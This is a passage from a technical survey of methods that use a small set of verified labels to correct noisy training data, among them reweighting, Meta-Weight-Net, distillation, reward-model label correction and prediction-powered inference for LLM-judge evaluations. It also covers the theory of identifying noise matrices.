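| Trusted images alone | 46.6 | 9.9 | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Noisy data, equal weights | 68.0 | 50.7 | 59.5 | 37.8 |
| Noisy data, random weights | 86.1 | 58.0 | 69.5 | 36.6 |
| Best rival that used the trusted images | 86.6 | 59 | 86.0 | 55.8 |
| Learned weights | 86.9 | 61.3 | 86.7 | 59.3 |

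Random weights did almost as well as learned weights on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise. For each example, the researchers drew a number from a bell curve around zero and replaced negative numbers with zero, which drops about half of every batch at random. This scored 86.1% without any gold labels, against 86.9% for the learned weights, so about 18 of the 19 points that learned weights gained over equal weights did not depend on gold labels. Ren and colleagues suspect that random weights act as a strong regulariser, meaning that they make it harder for the network to memorise individual labels. Gold loss correction also gained almost nothing from its gold labels under uniform noise.

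The trusted images mattered much more with background flips, where learned weights beat random ones by 17 points on CIFAR-10 and by almost 23 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, a simpler method got most of this benefit. An ordinary network that stopped training early and then trained a little longer on the 100 trusted images reached 85.2%, 1.5 points behind the learned weights. Another rival reached 86.0%, but it was also given the share of wrong labels in each class. On CIFAR-100, the learned weights beat the best rival by about 3.5 points.

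The trusted subset could also be tiny. In a version of the CIFAR-10 test where all the wrong labels named the same class, cutting the subset to 15 images across all ten classes lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points, and going beyond 100 images brought no further gain. Training further on the trusted images did badly with 15 images and caught up with reweighting only at around 1,000. Ren and colleagues conclude that the trusted images act more like a regulariser than like extra training data.

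That result is probably due partly to the simplicity of the noise. When every wrong label names the same class, one or two trusted images per class are enough to reveal the error. Correcting a narrower error requires trusted examples of the kind of image that is mislabelled. If pickups are 40% of trucks and trucks are a tenth of the photographs, 15 photographs drawn at random have a 54% chance of including no pickups. The trusted automobiles, which look somewhat like pickups, may then raise the weight of pickups labelled "automobile".

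### Meta-Weight-Net

The weights in this method fluctuate because the program recalculates them for every batch. *Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) returned to the older idea that an example's weight should depend on its loss, but used the trusted subset to learn the function that relates them. A second, small network takes an example's loss and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. It has one hidden layer of 100 units, or about 300 parameters, which is enough to approximate a wide range of functions.

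At each training step, the program first computes a trial update to the classifier using the current weights. It then measures how the trusted loss after that update depends on the small network's parameters, and adjusts those parameters to lower the loss. Finally, it discards the trial update and makes a real one with the new weights. The same dot product determines the adjustment. An example whose gradient has a positive dot product with the trusted gradient pushes the curve up at that example's loss value, and one with a negative dot product pushes it down. Examples with the same loss share one weight, so the curve averages over many examples and changes slowly.

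The curve learned with the trusted subset matched one of the older rules under label noise and the other under class imbalance. With 40% uniform noise, the weight fell as the loss rose, and nearly all the large weights went to correctly labelled images. With correct labels but very unequal classes, the weight rose with the loss. On Clothing1M, the set of shop photographs with real label errors, the weight rose at first and then fell, so moderately difficult examples counted more than the easiest or the most suspicious ones. Using 7,000 clean images as the trusted subset, Shu and colleagues reached 73.7% accuracy on Clothing1M, compared with 68.9% for ordinary training.

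*CMW-Net* (2022), which introduces a version that also considers an example's class, says the trusted subset must have balanced classes as well as clean labels. A curve based on loss alone also can't separate wrong labels the network has already fitted from correct ones with the same loss. If every pickup is labelled "automobile", the network soon fits that label and the loss becomes small. The mislabelled pickups then get the same weight as any other easy example, and a handful of trusted pickups can't lower their weight without lowering the weight of everything else at that loss.

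### Conflicting comparisons with gold loss correction

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the reweighting method of Ren and colleagues against their own gold loss correction, and got far worse results from reweighting than Ren and colleagues had. Averaged over both kinds of noise and three sizes of trusted subset, the area under the error curve on CIFAR-10 was 27.3 for reweighting, 6.9 for gold loss correction and 42.6 for no correction. On CIFAR-100 it was 30.2 for gold loss correction and 70.0 for reweighting, which was worse than no correction (54.4) and slightly worse than training on the trusted examples alone (67.3).

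Hendrycks and colleagues don't explain these scores, but their set-up differed from Ren and colleagues'. Half of their range has corruption above 50%, where gold loss correction can infer the true labels behind flipped ones, while reweighting can only discard them. This accounts for some of the gap on flipped labels, but not for scores worse than no correction. They also trained a much narrower network for 75 epochs, whereas Ren and colleagues trained for the equivalent of at least 120 in their uniform-noise tests. Reweighting may need more training because it gives many examples in each batch no weight.

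The trusted subsets were also much larger, from 2,500 to 12,500 images, and the extra images seem to have hurt. On CIFAR-100 with uniform noise, the area for reweighting rose from 68.5 with 5% of the data trusted to 72.8 with 25%. Zhang and Pfister (2021), in *Learning Fast Sample Re-weighting Without Reward Data*, similarly found that the method gained little from more trusted data on CIFAR-10, and that too much of it could lower accuracy. It isn't clear why more trusted data would hurt.

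Shu and colleagues compared all three methods with 1,000 trusted images and 40% noise, and found them much closer together. In their flip noise, the wrong labels of each class went to two other classes. These are percentages of new photographs classified correctly:

| Data and noise | Reweighting | Gold loss correction | Meta-Weight-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 86.9 | 88.3 | 89.3 |
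| CIFAR-100, uniform | 60.8 | 61.3 | 67.7 |
| CIFAR-10, flips | 85.7 | 88.9 | 87.5 |
| CIFAR-100, flips | 51.0 | 62.2 | 58.6 |

Only the first figure for reweighting is identical, including its margin of error, to the one that Ren and colleagues published, so it may be a copy rather than a new measurement. Under uniform noise, the original reweighting method comes within 1.5 points of gold loss correction, which suggests that the very large gap reported in 2018 was mostly due to the set-up. Under label flips, gold loss correction beats both reweighting methods. A noise matrix describes those errors exactly, so the corrected network can learn from labels to which the reweighting methods give less weight.

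### Why the method stops working late in training

Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, worked out mathematically how the weights change during training. They studied a version in which each example keeps its own weight from step to step, starting at 1/2 and staying between 0 and 1. The classes are +1 and −1. Let uᵢ be the network's output for example i minus its label, and let K(xᵢ, xⱼ) measure how similar two inputs are to the network, as the dot product of the gradients of its output for each. Then, to a good approximation,

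change in wᵢ ∝ uᵢ × Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) uⱼ

where j runs over the trusted examples.

The network initially outputs zero for every input, so each u starts as minus the label. If trucks are labelled +1 and automobiles −1, a correctly labelled untrusted truck has uᵢ = −1. A trusted truck also has u = −1, and its similarity to the untrusted truck is positive, so the product of the two u's and the similarity is positive. A trusted automobile has u = +1 and a negative similarity, so the product is again positive. Every trusted example therefore raises the untrusted truck's weight. If the untrusted truck is mislabelled "automobile", uᵢ is +1 and every trusted example lowers its weight.

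This leads to three phases. In the alignment phase, the weights of correctly labelled examples rise to 1 and those of mislabelled examples fall to 0. In the filtering phase, the weights stay there while the network learns from the clean examples, and its errors on the trusted subset shrink. Those errors, the uⱼ in the formula, also drive the changes in the weights. Once the errors are close to zero, the sum is no larger than the approximation errors in the calculation, and the method can no longer reliably tell clean examples from noisy ones. In this third phase, the theorem no longer guarantees that the noisy examples' weights stay at 0, though it doesn't prove that they must rise. In a test on two classes of handwritten digits, those weights drifted slightly and slowly away from zero.

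When Zhang, Holtz and colleagues ran Meta-Weight-Net on CIFAR-10 with 50% uniform noise, accuracy fell from 85.6% at the best epoch to 74.5% at the last. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 58.2% to 46.5%. The earlier papers had not reported this problem. Ren and colleagues wrote that their method didn't need early stopping, and Shu and colleagues found that their weights stabilised. Longer training may explain the difference, since Shu and colleagues stopped after 40 or 60 epochs and the 2025 runs went past 100. Stopping at the best epoch requires some way to recognise it, and the obvious way is a further set of gold labels not used in training.

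The theorem relies on strong assumptions, including a fully connected and extremely wide network, only two classes, squared-error loss and small steps. The hardest assumption to meet is that any two inputs of the same class have a positive similarity and any two of different classes a negative one. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues show that a weaker condition is enough, in which the threshold need not be zero, and they check it on the handwritten digits. Even this condition requires every pickup to look more like every other truck than like any automobile. It is the assumption most likely to fail when people confuse two classes because they look alike.

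They also use the formula to build a cheaper method that needs no trial step. For each untrusted image, it does the following:

1. It takes the network's internal description of the image, from the layer just before the output, and subtracts the average description of the trusted images.
2. It measures the similarity to every trusted image and averages these similarities by class.
3. It subtracts the second-highest class average from all the similarities, so that on average only the closest class stays positive.
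4. It adds up the similarities to trusted images with the same label, subtracts a scaled-down sum of the others, and uses the total to move the weight.

A high total should raise the weight. (The published formula has a minus sign at this point, which would do the opposite and looks like a slip.)

With 2,000 trusted images, this method scored 87.0% on CIFAR-10 with 50% uniform noise, against 87.3% for FINE, which selects examples without gold labels. On CIFAR-100 with 40% of labels moved to a related class, it scored 73.2% and FINE scored 61.7%. Again, the gold labels helped when the errors tended toward a particular class. The method also came first on labels that Wei and colleagues collected from crowd workers, where the errors were made by people, but the gain was smaller. On the noisiest version of CIFAR-10, it scored 85.6%, against 83.8% for the best rival.

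### Building the trusted subset from the noisy data

Zhang and Pfister tried to do without gold labels altogether. They keep a store of training examples, 2,000 for CIFAR, and use it in place of the trusted subset. To fill it, they take a trial step and compare each example's loss before and after:

score = loss before the step − loss after the step

The store holds the examples with the highest scores, averaged over time and balanced across classes. An example that the network has already fitted scores low because its loss has little room to fall. A mislabelled example should also score low, because wrong labels tend to be harder to fit, at least early in training. The method updates only the last layer in the trial step. This cuts the extra training time to between 47 and 87%, whereas Ren and colleagues' method took four to five times as long as ordinary training in the same comparison.

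On CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise, the full method reached 93.7% accuracy, against 86.9% for reweighting with gold labels. Part of the lead comes from relabeling images based on the network's own predictions and blending pairs of images. But with a large enough store, the method matched the older one at every size of trusted subset even without these additions. Zhang and Pfister conclude that real trusted data is "dispensable". This comparison is weak support for that claim, since random weights do almost as well as gold labels under uniform noise on CIFAR-10. Their test with 40% of labels moved to similar-looking classes is more convincing, with 93.6% against 90.8%.

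The substitute works only while wrong labels are harder to fit than right ones. With 80% uniform noise, more wrong labels got into the store and accuracy fell noticeably, to 82.8% on CIFAR-10 and 46.7% on CIFAR-100. A consistent mistake should cause trouble at much lower noise levels, as it does for Relabeler's clean set, because mislabelled pickups can enter the store and then raise the weight of other mislabelled pickups.

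Even when all the labels are right, the choice of trusted examples matters. In *Improving Generalization via Meta-Learning on Hard Samples*, Jain, Suggala and Shenoy (2024) first trained an ordinary classifier on ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes. They ranked the training images by how clearly the classifier preferred the recorded label to the next most likely one, and set some aside to guide the reweighting. Accuracy on new photographs was 85.1% with the hardest images as the guide, 83.9% with random images and 83.2% with the easiest, compared with 84.1% without reweighting. Reweighting steers the network towards doing well on images like those in the guide. When Jain and colleagues used drawings, paintings and sculptures as the guide, accuracy on other such pictures rose from 46.1% to 49.1%, and accuracy on ordinary photographs also rose slightly.

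Picking hard examples is risky when the labels are noisy, because a wrong label also makes an example look hard. Jain and colleagues report that their selection rule is not competitive when label noise is very high. Telling hard examples from mislabelled ones then requires someone who can judge the hard ones correctly.

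## Relabelling, filtering and correcting averages with verified labels

Reweighting can discount a wrong label but can't correct it. Relabelling methods keep the photographs and replace their labels.

### Distillation

Distillation mixes the recorded labels with the predictions of a classifier trained on the gold labels alone. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Distillation*, worked out how much weight each should get. Let y be the recorded label, written as a list with a 1 for the recorded class and a 0 for every other, and let s be the classifier's list of probabilities. The network then trains on

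new label = λy + (1 − λ)s

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Let R_y and R_s be the average squared distances of y and s from the true label. If the two errors are independent and the classifier has no consistent bias, the best λ is R_s / (R_y + R_s), and the average squared distance of the new label is

R_y R_s / (R_y + R_s)

This is smaller than either R_y or R_s. If R_y is 0.4 and R_s is 0.6, the best λ is 0.6 and the result is 0.24, so even a classifier that is worse than the recorded labels can improve them. (The paper's practical rule for choosing λ seems to have its two terms swapped, because it gives the recorded labels more weight when the classifier is better.) The improvement depends on the errors being unrelated, because mixing can't correct an error that the classifier and the recorded labels share, such as labelling pickups as automobiles.

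Li and colleagues tested distillation on Flickr photographs that a program had labelled by matching titles and tags to Wikipedia entries. A photograph labelled with a sport might show only the spectators. In the sports collection, crowd workers had verified half of the training labels. Mean average precision, which is high when a network ranks the right photographs for each class above the wrong ones, was 44.0 for training on the verified half alone, 50.7 for training on all the labels without correction, and 53.5 for distillation. It was 54.1 with every label verified. Distillation therefore closed most of the gap between uncorrected and fully verified labels, although half of the labels had already been checked.

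With fewer gold labels, distillation can do a lot of damage. These are the areas under the error curve that Hendrycks and colleagues measured on CIFAR-100 with uniform noise, where lower is better:

| Share of data trusted | Gold labels alone | No correction | Distillation | Gold loss correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82.4 | 48.8 | 87.5 | 42.4 |
| 10% | 67.3 | 48.4 | 61.2 | 33.9 |
| 25% | 52.2 | 45.4 | 39.8 | 27.3 |

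With 5% of the data trusted, the classifier has to learn what a beaver looks like from about 25 photographs, and its predictions are worse than many of the labels they are meant to improve. Gold loss correction trains its first network on the untrusted data and uses the gold labels only to choose which of that network's outputs to average, so it needs much less information from the same photographs. An average of 25 numbers between 0 and 1 has a standard error of at most 0.1, however complicated the photographs are. But distillation can treat different trucks differently, which the matrix can't, so with enough trusted photographs of pickups it could correct their labels too.

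### Learning the correction

A label-cleaning network learns to predict the verified label from the recorded one. In *Learning From Noisy Large-Scale Datasets With Minimal Supervision*, Veit, Alldrin and colleagues (2017) built one for Open Images, a collection of 9 million photographs in 6,012 classes. An automatic classifier had supplied about nine labels per photograph, and roughly 27% of them were false. For another 40,000 or so photographs, the researchers had both the automatic labels and human judgments of whether those labels were correct.

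The cleaning network takes in a description of the photograph and its whole list of recorded labels, and puts out an adjustment:

cleaned labels = recorded labels + adjustment, cut off at 0 and 1

Training on the 40,000 photographs brings the cleaned labels closer to the verified ones. An image classifier trains at the same time on the cleaned labels of the 9 million photographs and the verified labels of the 40,000.

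Since the adjustment depends on the photograph, it can handle errors that a noise matrix can't. The label "coconut", for example, may refer to a drink, a fruit or a tree. If enough pickups were recorded as "automobile" and verified as "truck", the network could learn to change "automobile" to "truck" on pickups and leave it on cars. But it needs both the recorded and the verified label for the same photographs, whereas gold loss correction needs only the verified label.

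With the cleaning network, average precision pooled over all labels rose from 83.8 to 87.7. Training the original classifier a little further on the verified labels gave 85.9. When every class counted equally, the cleaning network raised the score from 61.8 to 62.4, while the further training lowered it to 61.5. The cleaning network helped most in classes where 20 to 80% of the recorded labels were false. In the worst classes, nearly every recorded label was wrong, so the verified photographs contained almost no true examples to learn from. People checked only the labels that the automatic classifier proposed, so the scores don't account for correct labels it missed.

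Zheng, Awadallah and Dumais (2019), in *Meta Label Correction for Noisy Label Learning*, do without the double labels by borrowing the nested problems from reweighting. Their correction network g, with parameters α, takes an untrusted example and its recorded label and puts out a probability for every class. The classifier f, with parameters w, trains on those probabilities:

w*(α) = the w that minimises the average loss of f on the labels from g

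α* = the α that minimises the loss of f on the trusted subset, when f has parameters w*(α)

In the main experiments, the program looks five training steps ahead instead of training the classifier f to the end. It changes g to improve f's performance on the trusted subset, and never compares a corrected label with the true one.

These accuracies are averages over two kinds of artificial noise and ten noise strengths, with 1,000 gold labels per dataset. The Yahoo task is to classify questions by topic.

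| Data | Meta-Weight-Net | Gold loss correction | Meta label correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.0 | 50.5 | 53.7 |
| Yahoo | 60.2 | 68.0 | 73.7 |

Meta-Weight-Net does badly here mostly because the average includes very strong noise, where few recorded labels should get any weight. Gold loss correction does about as well as meta label correction on CIFAR-10, as expected, since the artificial errors depend only on the class. On Clothing1M, which has real labelling errors, all three methods used 50,000 hand-labelled pictures. Meta label correction reached 75.8% accuracy, and the other two methods each reached 73.7%.

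The extra freedom makes the method more dependent on its gold labels. For CIFAR-10, 1,000 gold labels have to guide the training of a correction network with about 18,000 parameters, compared with roughly 300 for Meta-Weight-Net. A consistent mistake in the trusted subset can also do more harm than it would in reweighting. If pickups in the trusted subset are labelled "automobile", the network may learn to change correct "truck" labels on untrusted pickups to "automobile".

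Verified labels can also train a filter. The network in *CleanNet* (2017) predicts whether an image belongs to its recorded class by comparing it with a typical representation of that class. It is meant to work on classes whose labels nobody has verified too, which would greatly reduce the checking needed in a dataset with thousands of classes. However, a filter can't supply the right label for an image it rejects.

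### A test on preference data

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and those scores guide the language model's training. The reward model learns from ratings by people or other AI systems, and some answers are much harder to rate than others.

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates two error rates for each answer: the chance that it gets a bad mark if it is good, and the chance that it gets a good mark if it is bad. It corrects each mark by putting these rates into the formula that El Mansouri and colleagues used with a single pair of rates for all questions. To find the rates, it matches the answers and their corrected marks to a small clean set, using a technique called optimal transport to keep the total difference in content and marks as small as possible. A small network then adjusts the rates to reduce that difference further. So if an answer resembles clean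 answers with bad marks, its corrected mark should move towards "bad". The reward model then trains with backward correction, using each answer's own rates.

The researchers turned the ratings in three public datasets of rated answers into good and bad marks. They kept 5% of the training marks clean and corrupted the rest. They trained a separate model on the clean marks and used its predictions to set each answer's chance of a wrong mark. They compared their method with 20 others on clean test data. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

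| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Meta-Weight-Net | 0.062 | 0.423 | 0.716 |
| Gold loss correction | 0.076 | 0.422 | 0.702 |
| Best method without clean marks | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| Best rival with clean marks | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| Pan and colleagues' method | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Clean labels did not guarantee better results. On HelpSteer, nine of the twelve methods without them beat gold loss correction, which used them. Separate error rates mattered more. When Pan and colleagues replaced them with one rate for all answers, R² on HelpSteer fell from 0.343 to 0.100. With forward correction instead of backward correction, R² was 0.232, although forward correction had done better in Patrini and colleagues' image experiments.

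The corrected reward model also improved the language model trained with it. On HarmBench, a test that uses harmful requests, a Qwen model's safety score was 0.665 with the uncorrected reward model, 0.749 with the best competing method and 0.794 with the corrected reward model.

The experiment used artificial errors, placed according to a model's predictions, so real raters' mistakes may be harder to estimate. The "clean" labels are the datasets' original ratings, which in UltraFeedback came from an AI system. If that system consistently overrated some kind of answer, the clean set and the test set would both contain the mistake, so it would not show up in the scores.

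### Correcting an average

Sometimes nobody needs a better model or a corrected label for each example. A company may only want to know what share of its chatbot's answers are good. An AI judge can mark 10,000 answers cheaply, but its marks may be biased, and experts can check only a few hundred. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, combines the two:

estimate = judge's average on the unchecked answers − (judge's average on the checked answers − experts' average on the checked answers)

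Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. Experts check another 200, drawn at random from the same source. The judge passes 82% of those and the experts pass 70%, so the judge's pass rate is 12 points too high. Subtracting 12 points from the original 80% gives a corrected estimate of 68%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is right on average for any number of answers, and gives its variance:

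variance = p(1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m

Here n is the number of unchecked answers, m the number of checked ones, p the judge's pass rate, d the share of answers on which judge and experts disagree, and b the judge's average error. If, among the 200 checked answers, the judge passed 28 that the experts failed and failed 4 that the experts passed, then d is 0.16, b is 0.12, and the 95% confidence interval is 68 ± 5.3%. The experts' marks alone would give 70 ± 6.4%, and the judge's alone would give 80 ± 0.8%, a narrow interval that is probably centred about 12 points too high. Running the judge on 10,000 more answers would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 checked answers.

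A bad judge can make the estimate less precise than the experts' marks alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = experts' average + λ × (judge's average on the unchecked answers − its average on the checked ones)

With λ = 1 this is the original formula, and with λ = 0 it does not use the judge. The program sets λ from the data. With enough checked answers, the result is essentially never worse than using the experts alone. It can be worse with very few, so *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 human labels for its software.

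The correction assumes that the judge overstates the pass rate by as much on the unchecked answers as on the checked ones. Random sampling makes this true on average. Suppose half the answers are easy to check and half are hard, and the judge's pass rate is 2 points too high on the easy ones and 22 points too high on the hard ones. A random sample will show an error of about 12 points. If the experts check only easy answers to save time, they will find an error of 2 points and report 78%, and checking more easy answers will only make them more confident in that figure. Answers can have different chances of being checked if those chances are known and the experts' results are weighted to match, but weighting can't correct for answers that had no chance of being checked.

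*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) offers an estimator that allows for differences between the checked and unchecked answers, but it requires an assumption about the judge. It would be enough to assume that the judge passes the same share of good answers in both sets, and the same share of bad ones. These two shares define a two-class noise matrix. The assumption fails if the judge passes bad answers more often when they are hard.

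The judge must also stay unchanged once the experts' marks come in. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the guarantees require predictions made independently of the data used for the estimate. If someone rewrites the judge's instructions until it agrees with the experts on those 200 answers, the judge will look more accurate on them than it is on other answers.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the method from simple pass rates to search rankings, where people judge individual documents but the score is for the whole query, and tests it on a public benchmark and in a live product. The correction still doesn't identify which answers the judge got wrong, so the corrected figure of 68% can't provide training labels.

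The table compares the uses of a trusted subset. Each of them also assumes that the gold labels are right.

| Method | What it learns from the trusted subset | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Gold loss correction | The average error rates for each class | All examples of a class share the same error rates |
| Reweighting | Which untrusted examples push the network in a useful direction | The trusted examples include the kinds that are mislabelled, and enough untrusted labels are right |
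| Meta-Weight-Net | A curve that turns an example's loss into a weight | Right and wrong labels have different losses |
| Distillation | A complete classifier | There are enough gold labels to train one, and its errors are unrelated to those in the recorded labels |
| Label-cleaning network | The step from recorded to verified label for a given image | The same images have both labels, and similar images have similar errors |
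| Filtering | Whether an image fits its recorded class | What a bad fit looks like carries over to unchecked images and classes |
| Meta label correction | A replacement label for each example | Corrections that help on the trusted subset are also right elsewhere |
| Pan and colleagues' method | Two error rates for each answer | Similar answers deserve similar marks, and the clean set covers the same kinds of answer |
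| Prediction-powered inference | The judge's average error | The checked answers are a random sample, and nobody tuned the judge on them |

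## What trusted labels supply that untrusted data cannot

The methods in that table use their gold labels differently, but they all need them to determine which explanation of the untrusted labels is true. Several explanations can fit the untrusted labels equally well, and collecting more of those labels won't help to tell which is correct.

### Two explanations for the same labels

Suppose a set of photographs shows two kinds of vehicle, P and Q, which a network can easily tell apart by shape. Labellers called 70% of the P photographs "truck" and 30% "automobile", and did the reverse for Q. The P vehicles may be trucks, with the labellers wrong 30% of the time, or automobiles, with the labellers wrong 70% of the time. Both explanations predict the same labels. With ten million more photographs, we could estimate the 70% more precisely, but we still couldn't tell which explanation is right.

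Forward correction can't distinguish between them either. With a matrix for 30% errors, the network fits the P labels by classifying every P vehicle as a truck, because 1 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.7. With a matrix for 70% errors, it fits them by classifying every P vehicle as an automobile, because 0 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.7 = 0.7. The losses are identical, but the two classifiers put every photograph in opposite classes. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, point out that with two classes it is always possible to swap the classes and replace the error rates with their complements without changing the recorded labels.

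A single gold label is enough to determine the labellers' error rate here. If an expert looks at one P photograph and sees a truck, the rate is 30%.

Most people would choose 30% without asking an expert, because they expect labellers to know what a truck is. They are probably right, but that is knowledge about the labellers, and it comes from outside the data. A lot depends on it. Suppose the labellers are wrong at the same rate η for both classes, and a classifier is wrong on a share r of the photographs. The classifier then disagrees with the recorded labels on a share

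η + (1 − 2η)r

With η = 0.3, the disagreement rate is 0.3 + 0.4r, so the classifier with the fewest real mistakes also has the fewest disagreements. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives this preserved ordering as the reason simply fitting noisy labels can work. With η = 0.7, the rate is 0.7 − 0.4r, so a classifier that is always wrong has the fewest disagreements.

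The assumption must be stronger when the noise varies from example to example. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* requires the two error rates to add up to less than one at every input. Labellers who call every pickup an automobile violate this assumption, even if nearly all their other labels are right.

### Many noise matrices for one dataset

If we assume that most labels are right, we can rule out the swap, but many explanations remain. In a third group of vehicles, R, the labellers chose "truck" 45% of the time. The table gives the true share of trucks in each group under four explanations.

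| Group | Labelled "truck" | No labelling errors | 30% of trucks mislabelled, no automobiles | 30% of both mislabelled | 70% of both mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70% | 70% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| R | 45% | 45% | 64% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Q | 30% | 30% | 43% | 0% | 100% |

For example, if 30% of trucks are mislabelled and automobiles never are, R must contain 0.45 / 0.7 = 64% trucks. Every explanation fits the recorded labels exactly, and in all but the last, most labels are right. But a classifier should call a vehicle in R an automobile if there are no errors, and a truck if only trucks are mislabelled.

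Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, show that this ambiguity remains as long as the distribution of each class is unrestricted. They mix a little of one class into the other and adjust the error rates so that the observed data stay the same. The noise matrix is therefore not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data would not determine its value. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) reaches the same conclusion for neural networks. A network can match the distribution of the noisy labels perfectly without any guarantee about the true ones.

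A few gold labels quickly narrow down the possible explanations. If there are no labelling errors, 30% of the P vehicles are automobiles, so ten P photographs chosen at random will include at least one automobile 97% of the time. One correctly identified automobile in P rules out both explanations in which P contains only trucks.

### Anchor points

Methods without a trusted subset have to make an assumption instead. Patrini and colleagues assume that every class has an anchor point, an input that certainly belongs to it. If x is certainly a truck, then the probability that x gets the label "automobile" is the probability that a truck gets that label, so one anchor point gives a whole row of the noise matrix. Their program looks for anchor points as follows:

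1. It trains a network on the noisy labels.
2. For each class, it finds the input to which the network gives that class's label the highest probability.
3. It uses the network's output for that input as the row for the class.

In most of their experiments, they took an input at the 97th percentile instead of the highest. In the example, the program would pick a P vehicle for "truck" and a Q vehicle for "automobile", and estimate that labellers mislabel 30% of each.

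Blanchard and colleagues worked out which assumptions are needed for two classes. The shares of wrong labels among the examples recorded as each class must add up to less than one, and neither class may be a mixture that contains some of the other. This second condition, which they call mutual irreducibility, is weaker than assuming anchor points. Under these assumptions, exactly one explanation fits the data, and it is the one with the most label noise that the data allow. If P were a mixture of trucks and automobiles with correct labels, the anchor method would still estimate that 30% of the labels were wrong.

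The search for anchor points also assumes that each label is more common in its own class than in any other. Some of Patrini and colleagues' tests violate this assumption. In one, 60% of the cats in CIFAR-10 had the label "dog" and 60% of the dogs had the label "cat", so the photographs most likely to carry the label "cat" were dogs. Accuracy was 87.6% with the true matrix and 77.6% with the estimated one, roughly the loss one would expect from swapping cats and dogs. On CIFAR-100, they moved 60% of each class's labels to the next class in a group of related ones. Accuracy was 68.4% with the true matrix, 15.9% with the estimated one, and 17.1% with no correction. More images would have led to the same wrong rows in this test, although Patrini and colleagues suggest that the estimator does badly on CIFAR-100 because there are few images per class. For the real errors in Clothing1M, they took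 the matrix from hand-checked labels.

Later methods change the assumption but still need one. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) relaxes the need for anchor points, and *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) still assumes a "diagonally dominant" matrix, roughly one in which correct labels prevail. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* replaces the single anchor point with a group of examples the network picks out as nearly pure. Averaging over a group makes the estimate much more stable, and the paper proves a limit on its error for a finite dataset. But if the purest group it can find is only 90% trucks, and labellers mislabel 30% of both classes, the group will carry the label "truck" 66% of the time instead of 70%, an error that more data won't remove.

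Zhang and colleagues restrict the classes by assuming that the logarithm of the odds between two classes is a linear function of some measured features. Mixing one class into the other generally breaks this linearity, so mixing can no longer hide the true error rates. They also require that the features not be redundant, because otherwise different parameters could again produce the same data.

The problem is worse when each example has its own error rates. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, consider one input that gets a positive label 70% of the time. The input may be positive with certainty, with labellers wrong 30% of the time. Or it may have a 70% chance of being positive, with labellers wrong on 10% of positives and 23.3% of negatives. If all inputs shared one noise matrix, the other inputs would help rule out some explanations, but here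 each input may have its own matrix. *MIND* (2026) avoids this by assuming a few basic patterns of error, each of which applies alone in some region of the network's internal representation. Several independent labels per example would also help. Liu and colleagues show that three are enough, and Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, require 2C − 1 for C classes, but even these results don't establish which class is which.

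### A short list of answers

All these results assume that labelling errors follow some pattern, but *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) assumes almost nothing about the errors. In its setting, a share α of the data comes from the target distribution, and the rest can be anything, including data an opponent chose after seeing the genuine part.

Suppose we want the average of the genuine points in a dataset. Half the data is genuine, and the fake half has the same shape but lies ten units to the right. No method can tell which half is genuine, but a learner can report both averages. A problem is list-decodable if an efficient algorithm can produce a list of m answers, at least one of which is within a chosen distance of the truth.

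The list can be short because a fake answer needs a lot of fake data to support it. Fake points that resemble the genuine ones hardly move the average, and fake points far from them form a separate cluster. If a quarter of the data is genuine, there is room for only about four clusters of that size. For data whose standard deviation is at most σ in every direction, Charikar and colleagues' algorithm produces on the order of 1/α candidates. One of them is within about

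σ √(log(2/α) / α)

of the true average, up to a constant factor. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in this formula, though the algorithm needs more untrusted data when there are more dimensions.

In semi-verified learning, the learner gets k verified points from the target distribution in addition to the untrusted data. Charikar and colleagues show that semi-verified learning and list-decodable learning can each be turned into the other.

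The learner can narrow a list of m candidates to a single answer by testing them on verified points, and about log m points are enough if the wrong candidates are wrong often. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate classifiers for a two-class task, one of them is right, and each wrong one matches a random gold label half the time. After 17 gold labels, the chance that any wrong candidate has matched them all is below 1%, because 999 / 2¹⁷ is about 0.008. For a million candidates, 27 labels are enough. But a classifier that is wrong only on pickups, when pickups are 4% of the photographs, will match all 17 labels about half the time.

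Suppose a method works with k verified points, but the learner has none. The learner can draw k points at random from the untrusted data and run the method as if they were verified. If a fraction α of the data is genuine, all k points are genuine with probability α^k, so about (1/α)^k draws should include one such set. With α = 1/4 and k = 3, that means 64 draws and 64 answers. One of the answers is probably good, but without verified points the learner can't tell which.

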